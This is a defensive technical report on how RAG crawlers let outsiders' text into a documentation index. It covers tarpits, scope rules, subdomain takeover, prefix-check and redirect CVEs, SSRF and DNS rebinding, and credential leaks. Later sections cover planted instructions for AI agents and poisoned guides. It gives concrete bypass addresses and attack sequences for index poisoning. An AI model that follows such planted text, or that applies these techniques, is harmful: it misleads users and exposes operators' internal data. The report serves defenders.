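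DigitalOcean's crawler skips a site if its robots.txt sets a crawl delay of more than 20 seconds. Someone who can edit that file could therefore keep the site's new pages out of the index by raising the delay above that limit, although the crawler reports the skipped URLs.

### Tarpits and endless sites

A crawler tarpit is a program that answers crawlers with an endless series of generated pages, each of which links to more. Website owners use tarpits against companies that collect text for training AI models. A pseudonymous developer released one called Nepenthes in January 2025. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes how its random links always lead back to its own generated pages. Nepenthes sends these pages slowly to delay the crawler and fills them with text from a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that imitates which words follow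 each other in a sample of writing. A similar tool, Iocaine, runs in front of an ordinary website and sends generated pages to the crawlers that the owner wants to trap.

Zhang and colleagues ran Iocaine on their own machine to measure how it affects a crawler. They compared it with the test site that ran out after 395 requests, which had the same page size and number of links per page. Iocaine supplied an average of 4.37 new URLs per request, and when they stopped the crawl at 1,500 requests, 5,053 URLs were still in the queue. Since each request removes one URL and adds more than four on average, such a crawl ends only when it reaches one of the crawler's own limits.

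Depth is a poor measure of trust, but it is effective at containing a maze of this kind. If every page leads to 4.37 new ones at each level, the bound from earlier in the section gives these totals, counting the entrance as depth 0:

| Hops into the maze | Pages |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 24 |
| 3 | about 108 |
| 5 | about 2,070 |
| 10 | about 3.3 million |

A maze with 100 new links on every page would have more than a million pages within three hops, so a depth limit works best together with a limit on links per page.

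On December 1, 2026, Cloudflare began charging $0.75 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At that rate, indexing 100,000 maze pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost only about $71 after the free monthly allowance. The maze could do more harm by using up the page limit, leaving no room for the documentation.

An operator's crawler may run into a tarpit even if nobody is targeting the operator. If the partner company in the example protects its site with one and does not recognize the crawler, the crawler may get the tarpit's pages instead of the integration guide. Cloudflare offers its own version, AI Labyrinth, which shows AI-generated pages to unauthorized crawlers and treats deep visits as a sign of a bot, since "No real human would go four links deep". Cloudflare's own indexing crawler has a default depth of five links.

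Obeying robots.txt does not reliably keep a crawler out of a maze of links. Zhang and colleagues found that the file on the public Nepenthes site excluded only the download directories, not the maze.

Removing duplicate pages does not always help either. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, captured the Nepenthes maze 511 times in the first half of 2026, and 495 of those captures were distinct documents. A homemade tarpit on a blogger's site was easier to detect because it reused a small pool of pages, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents.

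Text-quality filters are another possible defence. The researchers ran tarpit pages through three public pipelines that clean web text for model training. The pipelines kept at most 6.7% of the Nepenthes pages and 3.8% of the Iocaine pages. But when they rebuilt the homemade tarpit's page format and filled it with Markov text, 91.9% of the pages passed the pipeline behind FineWeb, a public training dataset. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs reduced this to 16.4%, so the filter was reacting to formatting. The same pipeline kept only 0.3% of a sample of real technical documentation, so an operator who copied it to protect a documentation index would lose nearly the whole index.

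Critics of Nepenthes argued that modern crawlers already limit the number of pages they take from one site. heise online's *Nepenthes* reports the developer's reply that, according to the tool's access data, even Google's crawler was not protected. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) provides better evidence that some large crawlers request a very large number of pages from one site. Silvers built a website for a fictitious company with practically unlimited generated pages and did not slow down or block any visitors. In five months, the site served a billion requests for 969,160,516 different URLs. OpenAI's GPTBot alone made about 151 million requests.

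The site spread its pages over many subdomains, more than a dozen of which received around 10 million requests each. Silvers suspects that many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website when managing traffic. If so, the owner of a domain could evade any per-host limit by creating more hosts. Bedrock's older crawler applies its speed limit per host per minute, while its page limit covers all the source URLs together.

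A crawler could also track how quickly new URLs appear. Baeza-Yates and Castillo suggest comparing the number of new URLs from a site with the number already seen to infer how deep to crawl. New URLs become rarer as the crawl of a finite site proceeds, but in a maze they keep appearing at the same rate. A large, busy forum might look much like a maze for the first few thousand pages, so a high rate is a reason to pause the crawl and inspect the queue rather than block the host automatically.

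## Which links the crawler may follow to other pages and sites

Depth and page limits control the size of a crawl, while the scope rule controls whose pages it contains. Six rules cover most of what crawlers offer. From narrow to wide, each lets more people put text in the index:

- Listed URLs only: the crawler fetches the addresses that the operator entered and follows no links. Only people who can edit those pages can add text.
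- Same path: the crawler also follows links to pages on the seed's host and under its path. Anyone who can publish there can add text.
- Same host: this brings in the rest of the host, including sections that other teams maintain.
- Same registrable domain: this brings in forum users, marketing staff and any outside companies that run services on the company's subdomains.
- External links for one hop: the crawler fetches pages on other sites if a page on the original site links to them, but ignores the links on those outside pages. The owners of the linked sites can now add text, and so can anyone who can place a link on a crawled page.
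- External links without limit: the crawler keeps following links from one outside site to the next until it reaches its depth or page limit. Anyone who can place a link on any of those sites can add text.

Bugs can defeat any of these rules, but for now we assume the crawler applies them correctly. The seed in the example is the product page at `https://docs.example.com/product/`, which links to the first seven pages in the table below. Only the blogger's tutorial links to the eighth. Each rule also allows everything that the narrower rules allow.

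| Linked page | Who writes it | Listed only | Same path | Same host | Same registrable domain | External, one hop | External, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs.example.com/product/install/ | company's writers | out | in | in | in | in | in |
| docs.example.com/archive/ | company's writers | out | out | in | in | in | in |
| a thread on community.example.com | any account holder | out | out | out | in | in | in |
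| acme.example.com/help/ | a customer named Acme | out | out | out | in | in | in |
| the partner's PDF guide | partner company | out | out | out | out | in | in |
| the code repository's front page | staff and outside developers | out | out | out | out | in | in |
| the tutorial on the third-party blog | the blogger | out | out | out | out | in | in |
| a plugin's page, linked from the tutorial | unknown | out | out | out | out | out | in |

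The same-host rule admits two pages, both by the company's own writers. The registrable-domain rule admits four, two of which have outside authors. Following external links for one hop admits seven, five of which are written wholly or partly by outsiders.

### Other hosts on the same domain

Companies often put very different sites under one domain. Cloudflare's developer documentation is at developers.cloudflare.com, for instance, and the forum in InfoQ's sample command is at community.cloudflare.com. A crawler that starts in the documentation and uses a registrable-domain rule could therefore reach the forum.

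Other companies may run some of the subdomains. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta et al., 2021) describes how an organization can use blog.example.com for a blog hosted by WordPress and shop.example.com for a shop run by Shopify. A software company might also give each customer a subdomain, as in the Acme example, and let the customer write the pages.

If a company stops using a subdomain but leaves its DNS record in place, a stranger can sometimes claim it. Squarcina and colleagues searched more than 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites and found 1,520 that an attacker could take over, on 887 (about 1.8%) of the sites. Six months after the researchers warned the owners they could reach, those owners had fixed only 31% of the vulnerable subdomains.

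Attackers do use this method. Portal and Burton, writing for the security company Infoblox, describe a group that took control of subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in February 2025. Hundreds of new URLs on a CDC subdomain then appeared in search results, where the agency's credibility improved their ranking. *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) lists UC Berkeley and Columbia University among the victims.

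The CDC pages led visitors to scams and malware, and neither source reports an attack on a RAG index. But a crawler with a domain-wide scope would accept a page on a hijacked subdomain if it found a link to that page. An old documentation page might still contain such a link, or the attacker could post one on the forum.

This risk depends on both the number of subdomains and the company's reputation. Squarcina and colleagues found that sites with more subdomains are more likely to have a vulnerable one. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), which examined real abuse, found that the likelihood of an attack depends on how easy the takeover is and on the domain's reputation. A well-known software company with many old subdomains would therefore be more likely to have a vulnerable one and more likely to be attacked.

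Vendors also mean different things by "subdomains". AWS's widest scope includes the forum. Cloudflare describes its option as following links to "subdomains of the source URL". Read literally, that covers beta.docs.example.com but not the forum, a sibling of the documentation host. An operator who depends on the difference should test with a page on a sibling host.

### The Public Suffix List

To apply a registrable-domain rule, a crawler must identify the part of a host name that one party registered. Keeping the last two parts of the name works for docs.example.com, but it reduces docs.example.co.uk to co.uk, which would put every site registered under co.uk in scope.

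No algorithm can find the right boundary, because each registry sets its own policy. Volunteers therefore maintain the Public Suffix List, a list of the suffixes under which people can register names directly. The registrable domain is the public suffix plus the part immediately before it.

The list also has a private section for companies that give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust each other. Its entries include github.io, where GitHub hosts its users' websites, and readthedocs.io. Without the list, a crawler could treat all of these users as one owner:

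| Host | Last two parts | Registrable domain under the list |
|---|---|---|
| docs.example.com | example.com | example.com |
| docs.example.co.uk | co.uk | example.co.uk |
| example.github.io | github.io | example.github.io |
| example.readthedocs.io | readthedocs.io | example.readthedocs.io |

A hosting service appears in the private section of the Public Suffix List only if its owner asks. The list's maintainers reject requests from third parties and generally decline small projects, which leaves large gaps. In May 2021, Squarcina and colleagues found that none of the 52,443 domains under which FreeDNS users could create subdomains were on the list. A registrable-domain rule would treat everyone who shares one of those domains as a single owner.

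A crawler that ships with an old copy of the list will also miss services added later. AWS does not explain how its crawlers determine the "primary domain", so an operator whose documentation is on a shared host should avoid that scope.

The list's maintainers warn that it is not meant as "any indication of security or trust". It can separate two GitHub users, but it can't separate the company's writers from its forum users, because both publish under example.com.

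### When the crawler follows external links

Under the narrower rules, an attacker has to get text onto a host within the scope. If the crawler follows external links, the attacker only has to place a link on a crawled page or control a site that a crawled page already links to.

Getting a link onto the company's site is often easier than publishing text there. The company might keep a page of community projects where staff write the descriptions but accept links from anyone with a relevant tool. A staff member checks a submitted link, sees an ordinary project page, approves the link and probably never looks again. The project's owner can then rewrite the page before a later sync.

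If the crawl already includes a forum, following external links from it adds less risk, because an attacker can post the false statement there directly. A link can still lead the crawler to an attacker's page that has no moderators and no replies from people who disagree.

The second route may require no action. The blogger's tutorial is in the index because a technical writer linked to it, perhaps years before the company had an assistant. If the blogger later sells the domain, the buyer takes over that place in the index.

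With a one-hop limit, the only outside sites that can add text to the index are those the company's own pages link to. If the documentation links to 25 outside sites, the company has to trust 25 more owners. A second hop could add another 250 sites if each linked page leads to ten more. It would also let anyone who can post a link in the comments under a linked blog tutorial add text to the index.

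### Defaults in current products

Firecrawl, which crawls websites and returns their text in a form suited to language models, has a one-hop limit. Cloudflare describes no such limit, so its general depth setting applies. At the default depth of 5, a crawler that reaches the blog at depth 1 can go four hops further.

| Crawler | Default scope | Wider settings | External links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, older | same host and path, plus linked files on any host | same host; same primary domain | no option for pages |
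| Bedrock, newer | same host and path | same host; same primary domain | no option |
| Cloudflare, sitemap mode (default) | pages listed in sitemaps | none, as it follows no links | no option |
| Cloudflare, discovery mode | same host | subdomains | off by default; no separate hop limit |
| Firecrawl | same host, below the start URL | same host; subdomains | off by default; one hop, homepages skipped |

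All five have a fairly narrow scope by default, so the crawler visits unrelated websites only if an operator allows it. The exception is how the older Bedrock crawler treats files. But people often copy sample configurations, some of which are wider than the defaults. AWS's sample for the newer Bedrock crawler uses `https://docs.example.com` as the seed and includes all subdomains and linked attachments. On the example site, this would bring in the forum and Acme's pages.

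Setting names can also be misleading. In the newer Bedrock crawler, `DOMAINS_ONLY` limits the crawl to the same host, not the whole registrable domain. Firecrawl's `crawlEntireDomain` lets the crawler leave the starting path, but subdomains need a separate setting. Cloudflare's crawl engine ignores the subdomain option when external links are on, according to the company's *Crawl websites*. A customer who turned on external links to reach the partner's guide would presumably also let in the forum, even with subdomains turned off.

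Firecrawl can also generate its settings from a plain-language description. Settings that the customer enters explicitly override the generated ones, so anyone who uses this feature should still turn external links off themselves.

Firecrawl skips external homepages to avoid pulling in an entire unrelated site. This does little against an attacker, who can link to any other page on that site. The one-hop limit is more useful, but customers should test it. In the support thread *externalUrls*, a6coin reported "huge explosions of pages" after turning on external links, even though the code seemed to stop after one page. The reply recommended a depth limit but did not explain the cause.

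Developers who build their own crawlers get less consistent defaults. Crawlee follows only links to the same hostname by default, while the library described in Spatie's *Filtering URLs* crawls every URL it finds, including those on external sites, unless the developer adds `internalOnly()`.

### Linked files outside the scope

The older Bedrock crawler makes an exception to its scope rule for linked files. According to AWS, if a crawled page links to a file of a supported type, such as a PDF, the crawler fetches it even from an unrelated domain, unless an exclusion pattern blocks that file type. In the example, the partner's PDF would enter the index under the default same-path rule, even though that rule keeps out the company's own archive.

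This crawler handles files much as if external links were turned on. An attacker who can place a link on a page under `/product/` can host a PDF anywhere and have its text indexed. AWS's sample configuration limits the crawl to one host and to addresses ending in `.html`, but it has no exclusion pattern for files, so according to AWS's description it would not keep out a PDF hosted elsewhere.

AWS gives `.*\.pdf$` as an example of a pattern that excludes PDFs, but it would also exclude the company's own PDF manuals. To exclude every PDF except those on docs.example.com, a developer would normally use a "negative lookahead", a part of a regular expression that rules out certain matches, but AWS rejects patterns with lookaheads. Adding an inclusion pattern for the manuals would not work either, because exclusion takes priority. It is simpler to exclude all PDFs from the crawl and upload the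 manuals separately. Each of the other supported file types needs its own exclusion.

The newer Bedrock crawler's `crawlAttachments` setting controls whether it fetches linked files. AWS does not give the default or explain whether the scope rule applies to those files. It does say that if inclusion patterns are set, the crawler fetches only URLs that match at least one of them. A pattern that begins with `https://docs\.example\.com/` should therefore keep out PDFs on other domains. The operator can check this by linking to a harmless PDF on another domain, running a sync and searching the index for a distinctive phrase from the file.

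### Adding outside pages as separate seeds

Indexing pages on other sites can be useful because documentation often depends on specifications that others publish. For example, AWS's crawler guide states that the crawler respects robots.txt in accordance with RFC 9309, with a link to the standard on another host. An assistant with only the guide in its index could not look up what the standard requires.

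Following external links is the easiest way to include pages from other sites. When a writer links to a new specification, the crawler picks it up at the next sync without any change to its settings. The link is also some evidence that the page is useful, but writers link for other reasons too, such as reporting a bug in another product or warning readers about bad advice. The crawler then stores the bad advice as a separate page, without the warning that appeared beside the link.

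The alternative is to add each outside page as a seed, so that a link an outsider posts later doesn't change the crawl's scope. In the newer Bedrock crawler, these seeds need a depth of 0. Because the depth setting applies to all the seeds in a data source, the operator should put them in a separate data source from the documentation.

Separate seeds take more work, and AWS's limit of ten per source makes them impractical for hundreds of pages. To find the pages worth adding, an operator could crawl with external links turned off and review the URLs the crawler skipped. Cloudflare's */crawl* describes how to list URLs skipped because of the crawl's scope settings. Sorting that list by host would show which outside sites the documentation relies on most.

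Cloudflare's ownership rule prevents customers from using an outside page as a seed. They could instead upload a copy of the specification to the index's built-in storage, which also stops the page's owner from changing the indexed text, but someone then has to replace the copy when a new version comes out.

They could also turn on external links and add include patterns, but the patterns have to name the host. One of Cloudflare's samples for the crawl engine turns on external links and uses the include pattern `**/api/v1/*`. The two asterisks match any characters, so the pattern would also match a page at `/api/v1/guide` on an unrelated site. A pattern that begins with `https://` and the partner's host name would not match that page.

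Firecrawl's include patterns may not limit which external pages the crawler visits. By default, they match only a URL's path, not its host. crawlex, an independent crawler that uses a port of Firecrawl's link filter, does not apply include patterns to external links. If Firecrawl's filter works the same way, even a pattern that specifies a host would not exclude other external pages.

Keeping a list of approved hosts takes less work than adding a separate seed for every page. Algolia's *What can I crawl with the Crawler* describes a crawler that stays within a list of allowed domains and requires customers to verify any domain they add. Operators who maintain their own list need to be careful with shared hosts, because approving all of `github.io`, rather than one account's subdomain such as `example.github.io`, admits pages from anyone who opens a GitHub account. Some firewalls use the Public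 Suffix List to reject `*.github.io` as too broad while allowing `*.github.com`, and a crawler could run the same check.

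## How scope checks fail through URL matching, redirects and internal addresses

A scope rule protects an index only if the crawler compares addresses correctly and applies the comparison to the page it downloads. RecursiveUrlLoader, a LangChain crawler that follows links from a start URL, has failed at both. An option that is on by default should keep it on the starting site, but three flaws published between 2024 and 2026 let it leave. Each has a CVE number, a public identifier for a software flaw.

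### Comparing addresses as text

CVE-2024-0243 affected the Python version. MITRE's *Server-side Request Forgery In Recursive URL Loader* (2024) describes a crawl that starts at `https://example.com` with a depth of 2. If an attacker controls the content there and adds a link to `https://example.completely.different/my_file.html`, the crawler downloads that file, even with `prevent_outside` turned on.

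A copy of the old code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and applications, shows the cause. The crawler treated both addresses as text and accepted any link that began with the start URL. In simplified form, the test was:

```
link.startswith("https://example.com")
```

The two addresses share their first 19 characters, so the link passed. `.different` is not a real top-level domain, but `.community` and `.company` are, and `https://example.community` would pass for the same reason.

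LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.1.0. The current code in LangChain's reference first requires the host and port to match exactly, and only then compares the beginnings of the addresses. With `https://example.com` as the start URL, the two tests give these results:

| Link | Old test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/install/` | accepted | accepted |
| `https://example.completely.different/my_file.html` | accepted | rejected |
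| `https://example.com.attacker.com/` | accepted | rejected |
| `https://example.com@attacker.com/` | accepted | rejected |
| `https://example.com:9999/` | accepted | rejected |
| `http://example.com/` | rejected | rejected |

The address with the @ sign leads to attacker.com, because the text before the @ is only a user name. Port 9999 is on the right machine, but a different program may be running there. LangChain's test of the fix, reproduced on the code-documentation site Supermodel, requires the crawler to reject URLs that use a different port or switch from HTTPS to HTTP.

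The old test let in other hosts only if the start URL ended with the host name. A trailing slash, as in `https://example.com/`, would have kept them all out. The repaired version still compares paths as text, so the slash still matters. On a shared host, a start URL of `https://hosting.example/acme` would also admit `https://hosting.example/acme-support/`, which could belong to another customer.

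The JavaScript version of the loader still had the prefix test in February 2026, two years after the Python flaw became public. *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), an entry in GitLab's vulnerability database, gives `https://example.com.attacker.com` as an address that passed the test. The right-hand end of a host name determines who controls it, so the owner of attacker.com can create this name at no cost.

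The JavaScript loader also did not check for private network addresses, and GitLab warns that it would fetch links to them without restriction. With `preventOutside` on, a link that named a private address should have failed the prefix test, but an attacker could get past this test by creating `example.com.attacker.com` and making it resolve to the private address. Version 1.1.14 fixed both problems. According to the software company Docker, that version compares the origins of the two URLs (their scheme, host and port) and also checks the URL for safety before the first request.

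### Redirects after the check

Two weeks later, a way around the new check became public as CVE-2026-27795. A server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. Docker's *CVE-2026-27795* explains that the loader checked the URL and then let JavaScript's `fetch` function follow any redirects automatically. It never checked the final address. For example:

```
GET https://docs.example.com/go/partner    checked, allowed
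    302, Location: http://10.0.0.5/admin/  not checked
GET http://10.0.0.5/admin/                 fetched
```

Version 1.1.18 turns off automatic redirects. The loader now checks each redirect's target before requesting it, and follows only a limited number of redirects. One sentence in MITRE's *LangChain Community* (2026) gives the fixed version as 1.1.8, but the same record lists all versions below 1.1.18 as affected.

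With `preventOutside` on, the attacker needs an address on the starting site that redirects elsewhere. The site's owner can create one, and an outsider may find an "open redirect", a page that forwards visitors to whatever address its URL contains. Some forums use such pages to warn people that they are leaving the site.

Redirects can also bring in public pages from outside the scope. Docker describes the new check as protection against internal addresses and does not say whether the loader repeats the same-site comparison for each redirect. An operator can test for this by making a page on the documentation site redirect to an unrelated public host. If the crawler stores the text under the address it first requested, the outside page will appear to come from docs.example.com, and a reviewer who sorts the index by host will miss it.

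Rejecting every redirect would avoid the problem, but the crawler would lose pages that sites redirect for ordinary reasons, such as moving a page or sending visitors from HTTP to HTTPS.

Firecrawl's developers made the same mistake. A malicious site could redirect Firecrawl to a local address and obtain the response through Firecrawl's API, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-56800* (2024), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. The maintainers patched their cloud service on December 27, 2024, and reported that the flaw had exposed no user data. Two days later they patched the self-hosted scraping engines, except for the Playwright service, which loads pages in a browser. In March 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-32857* (2026) reported that in version 2.8.0 and earlier, this service checked the first URL but not the redirects.

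Components other than the crawler may also fetch URLs. For example, LangChain has a tool that downloads a web page and splits it into chunks by heading. Vulners' *CVE-2026-41481 LangChain* explains that this tool checked the first address but not the redirects it followed, until version 1.1.2 of the text-splitting package fixed the flaw. An operator who repairs only the crawler could therefore still have the same flaw in the next step.

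### Why the severity scores disagree

Severity scores for CVE-2024-0243 range from 3.7 to 8.1 out of 10. The lower one comes from huntr, the bug-bounty platform that assigned the CVE number, and the higher one from NVD, as Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) records. Both used CVSS, a scoring system that turns ratings of an attack's difficulty and damage into a number, but they gave different ratings:

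| Component | huntr (3.7) | NVD (8.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | local | network |
| Difficulty | high | high |
| Privileges the attacker needs | high | none |
| Another person must act | yes | no |
| Damage extends to other systems | yes | no |
| Loss of confidentiality | low | high |
| Damage to integrity | low | high |
| Loss of availability | none | high |

Neither set of ratings fits a documentation crawl well. The attacker edits a web page, which doesn't require local access to the crawler. Downloading an extra page would rarely take a system offline, so NVD's high rating for loss of availability is hard to justify.

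Severity scores for the redirect flaw vary similarly. GitHub scored it 4.1, Red Hat 6.5 and NVD 7.4, the last as listed by cve.yack.one. GitHub assumed that the attacker needs some privileges and learns little, while NVD assumed no privileges and a serious loss of confidentiality. The actual risk depends on the operator's network, since the same flaw might expose nothing on an isolated machine but a customer database on an office server. A low published score is therefore a poor reason to postpone an upgrade.

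### Addresses inside the operator's network

When a crawler fetches an attacker's public page, the attacker gets text into the index. When it fetches an internal address, it may take private information out of the operator's network. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), and three kinds of address are common targets:

- Cloud metadata services, usually at 169.254.169.254, give a cloud server information about itself. This can include temporary credentials for other cloud resources.
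- Localhost, usually 127.0.0.1, is the machine that runs the crawler. Its databases and control panels may accept local connections without a password.
- Private network ranges, such as addresses that begin with 10 or 192.168, contain an organization's internal machines.

An attacker outside the network normally cannot open these addresses, but a crawler running inside it can. The web scraper in AnythingLLM, an application for asking questions about documents, accepted the metadata address. According to *CVE-2024-0455* (2024), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a manager or administrator of the application could use the scraper to see the cloud server's credentials, even though that person might have no right to manage the server.

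Cloud providers have made this theft harder. The newer version of AWS's metadata service requires a token that the client must request first, and Google's and Microsoft's require a special header. A crawler that only follows links usually won't meet these requirements. Many internal web pages have no comparable protection.

A blocklist of internal addresses can also fail because the same address can be written in several ways. Open WebUI, an interface for running language models on one's own server, called a library function incorrectly when checking IPv6 addresses. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45331*, every IPv6 address therefore passed the check until version 0.9.0. Some IPv6 addresses are addresses from the older IPv4 system in a different notation, so the mistake also exposed private IPv4 networks.

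The list of blocked ranges in the open-source crawler Crawl4AI missed several such notations, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53754 Detail*. Its developers replaced the list in version 0.8.8. The new version rejects any address that is not reachable on the public internet and applies the same test to any IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50165 · Pypi · Crawl4Ai*. This is safer than a list because it also rejects unusual ranges that nobody thought to block.

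A correct scope check protects only the code paths that call it. Crawl4AI's server checked destinations when it returned results all at once, but not when it streamed them. Someone without an account could therefore request an internal page in streaming mode and receive its contents, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57573* (2026). Version 0.9.0 fixed this.

A scope rule can also admit internal pages even when it works as intended. If example.com has a staff wiki at wiki.example.com, the registrable-domain rule allows it, and a crawler on the company's network may be able to open it. Blocking private addresses would prevent this, but a company that wants its wiki in the index would need an exception for that host.

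### Reading the response through the assistant

In many applications, an attacker can trigger an internal request but never see the response. A RAG crawler makes the attack more useful because it stores what it fetches:

1. The attacker places a link on a crawled page, and the link redirects to an internal address.
2. At the next sync, the crawler follows the link, and the response goes into the index.
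3. The attacker asks the assistant a question that retrieves part of the response.

The attacker needs only permission to use the assistant, not access to the server. If the assistant is on a public documentation site, anyone can ask the question. A customer who asks an innocent question might also receive the internal text.

Open WebUI had a more direct version of this problem, because users could submit the address themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65958* (2025) describes a flaw that let any signed-in user make the application's retrieval function request arbitrary addresses, including internal ones. A later flaw let users bypass the address check with a redirect and immediately read the internal response through the same function, according to Checkmarx's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*.

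An attacker who relies on a scheduled crawl has to wait for a sync and then guess which question will retrieve the right chunk. Temporary credentials may expire before then, but a page that lists customers or internal host names can remain useful for months. The page's text stays in the index until a later sync or an administrator removes it.

### DNS rebinding

An address check can fail without a redirect if a host name resolves to different addresses at different times. DNS, the system that translates host names into numerical addresses, lets the owner of a domain choose the address for each name in it. In a DNS rebinding attack, the owner's DNS server first returns a public address, which passes the check. When the crawler looks up the name again to fetch the page, the server returns an internal address, although the URL has not changed.

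LangChain's package for OpenAI models had this weakness in a function that downloads images to estimate how many tokens they will use. GCVE's *GHSA-r7w7-9xr2-qq2r* (2026) describes the fix in version 1.1.14. The function now looks up the hostname once, checks all the resulting addresses, connects to one of them and follows no redirects.

The flaw did little harm there because the function passed the response straight to an image-processing library, which limited what an attacker could learn (GitLab, *CVE-2026-41488*, 2026). The same flaw would be worse in a crawler, which saves the response as text. Docker's description of the redirect fix in RecursiveUrlLoader does not mention making the loader connect to the address it checked, so version 1.1.18 may still be vulnerable to DNS rebinding.

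Under a same-host rule, the attacker would need to control the DNS records for docs.example.com. The risk is greater if the company allows outside hosts. The blogger in the example controls what the blog's name resolves to, so a list of approved host names would not stop a malicious blogger or a later owner of the domain. A firewall that blocks the crawler's connections to internal machines would stop the attack, because it checks the IP address when the crawler connects. Positive Technologies recommends such a restriction for Crawl4AI installations that cannot be upgraded immediately.

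### Crawling with a login

Companies also index internal pages on purpose, by giving crawlers passwords to protected documentation. AWS's newer Bedrock crawler can send a user name and password with its requests, fill in a login form, or sign in through SAML, a standard that lets employees use one company account for many sites. For the login form and SAML methods, the customer supplies the address of the login page and the location of each field.

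The crawler does not carry over permissions for individual pages, so everyone who uses the knowledge base gets the same access as the crawler's account. Suppose that account can read 3,000 pages of the staff wiki, while a new support agent can read only 1,200 of them. The agent can get text from the other 1,800 by asking the assistant the right question.

AWS directs customers who need permissions for individual documents to other connectors, such as those for SharePoint and OneDrive. A customer who has to use the web crawler could create an account for it that can open only the pages every user of the assistant may read. Separate knowledge bases for separate groups would also work, but would take more work to administer.

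Cloudflare (2025) added support for crawling protected sites in November 2025. Customers can specify up to five custom headers, which are extra lines that the crawler sends with its requests and can contain a password or an access token. Cloudflare's suggested uses include crawling internal documentation behind a company login.

If the site uses Cloudflare's own access system, the headers contain a "service token" that lets the crawler skip the login for individual users. Cloudflare warns that the token gives access to all content its policy covers. If that policy covers a whole intranet, the crawler could reach far more than the documentation.

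Cloudflare AI Search offers a public endpoint that can search several indexes at once and, according to InfoQ, requires no authentication. If a company made an index of protected pages available there, anyone on the internet could search the text of those pages without logging in to the original site.

### Whether credentials reach other hosts

A crawler that has a password and follows links to other hosts might send the password to those hosts. Cloudflare's instructions for authentication headers state that the crawler includes every header in each request "to your site", while its description of crawl settings refers more broadly to headers "sent with each request". Neither explains whether the crawler sends the headers to a host outside the account when the customer turns on external links.

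AWS does not address the question either, and its widest scope can include subdomains that outside companies run. If the crawler sends the password to one of these subdomains, the company that runs it could read the password in its server logs.

Scrapy, a popular open-source crawling framework, leaked credentials to other hosts. Version 2.10.1 kept the `Authorization` header, which often contains a password or token, when a site redirected it to a different domain, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-3574 Detail*. Corgea's *Scrapy authorization header leakage on cross-domain redirect* reports that Scrapy's developers fixed this in version 2.11.1 and, for the older series, in 1.8.4.

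The repair still missed redirects from HTTPS to HTTP on the same domain. Protect AI's *Authorization Header Leakage on Cross-Origin Redirects* explains that versions before 2.11.2 sent the header without encryption when a site redirected the crawler this way, so anyone able to intercept the connection could read the credentials.

Custom headers could be harder to protect. An HTTP client that removes `Authorization` when the host changes may still forward `CF-Access-Client-Secret`, the header that carries the secret in Cloudflare's two-header service-token setup. A crawler should therefore send each configured header only to the hosts specified for it.

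Operators can test, without risking a real password, whether their product sends a configured header to other domains. They can give the header a meaningless value, add a link from the documentation to a server they control on another domain, run a sync with external links turned on, and check the server's log for the header. A second test should use a documentation page that redirects to the same server, because a crawler may handle links correctly and still leak the header through a redirect.

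## Who can write on pages inside the scope, and what has been found there

A crawler that compares addresses correctly and checks every redirect will fetch only the pages its operator allowed. But a scope rule checks a page's address, not who wrote its content, and a single page can have many authors.

### Outsiders on approved pages

In the example, the company's technical writers maintain everything under `docs.example.com/product/`, so a same-path rule keeps out all text written by outsiders. Ordinary changes to the site could end this without changing any existing page's address. If the company turns on comments below each page, any reader can add text. If it turns the troubleshooting section into a wiki, readers can rewrite the instructions. It might also add a plugin directory under the same path and let each plugin's developer write the description. Even the strictest scope rule that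 follows links would admit all of this text.

Graf and colleagues suggest cutting comments out of training data, and a crawler could do the same before indexing a page. On a forum this would remove nearly everything, including the useful answers. It would not work on a wiki page either, because edits by different people form a single text.

Accepted documentation changes are the hardest outside contributions to separate from the official text, because they look the same once merged. Many software projects keep their documentation in a public repository, where outsiders propose corrections and a maintainer decides whether to merge them. The index therefore depends on the maintainer having read each correction carefully. Mickey Shmueli, who tested poisoned guides on Context Hub, said its review process seemed to "prioritize documentation volume over security review", as SC Media reports. Context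 Hub also lets coding agents annotate documents for other agents, according to LAP Blog. An agent that had read a planted page could repeat the false information in a note, and later agents would find it beside the official text.

Package registries, the sites from which developers download software libraries, usually let each publisher write the description of its own package. An operator who crawls a registry therefore indexes text from anyone who publishes there. Attackers already imitate such pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found hidden instructions for AI agents on websites, including one that posed as documentation for a Python library.

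### How much planted text survives processing

Graf and colleagues developed HALFLIFE, an analysis that estimates how often text planted on web pages would reach the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive. To avoid posting anything on live sites, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the software that prepared the training data for the open language model Olmo 3.

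| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the quality filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The last stage applies three filters in sequence. Rules about length, repetition and symbols keep 28.8% of the pages, a test for English keeps 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier keeps 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

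A company that indexes its own documentation has little need for such filters, which are designed to choose training data from the web at large. Without the third stage, the estimate for an index is

0.034 × 0.719 ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4% of pages, 18 times the share for pretraining. This is an extrapolation from the pretraining study, which did not test any RAG index. It assumes that the crawled pages resemble the general web, that the indexing software extracts text much as the study's tool did, and that an attacker can post on every page with comments.

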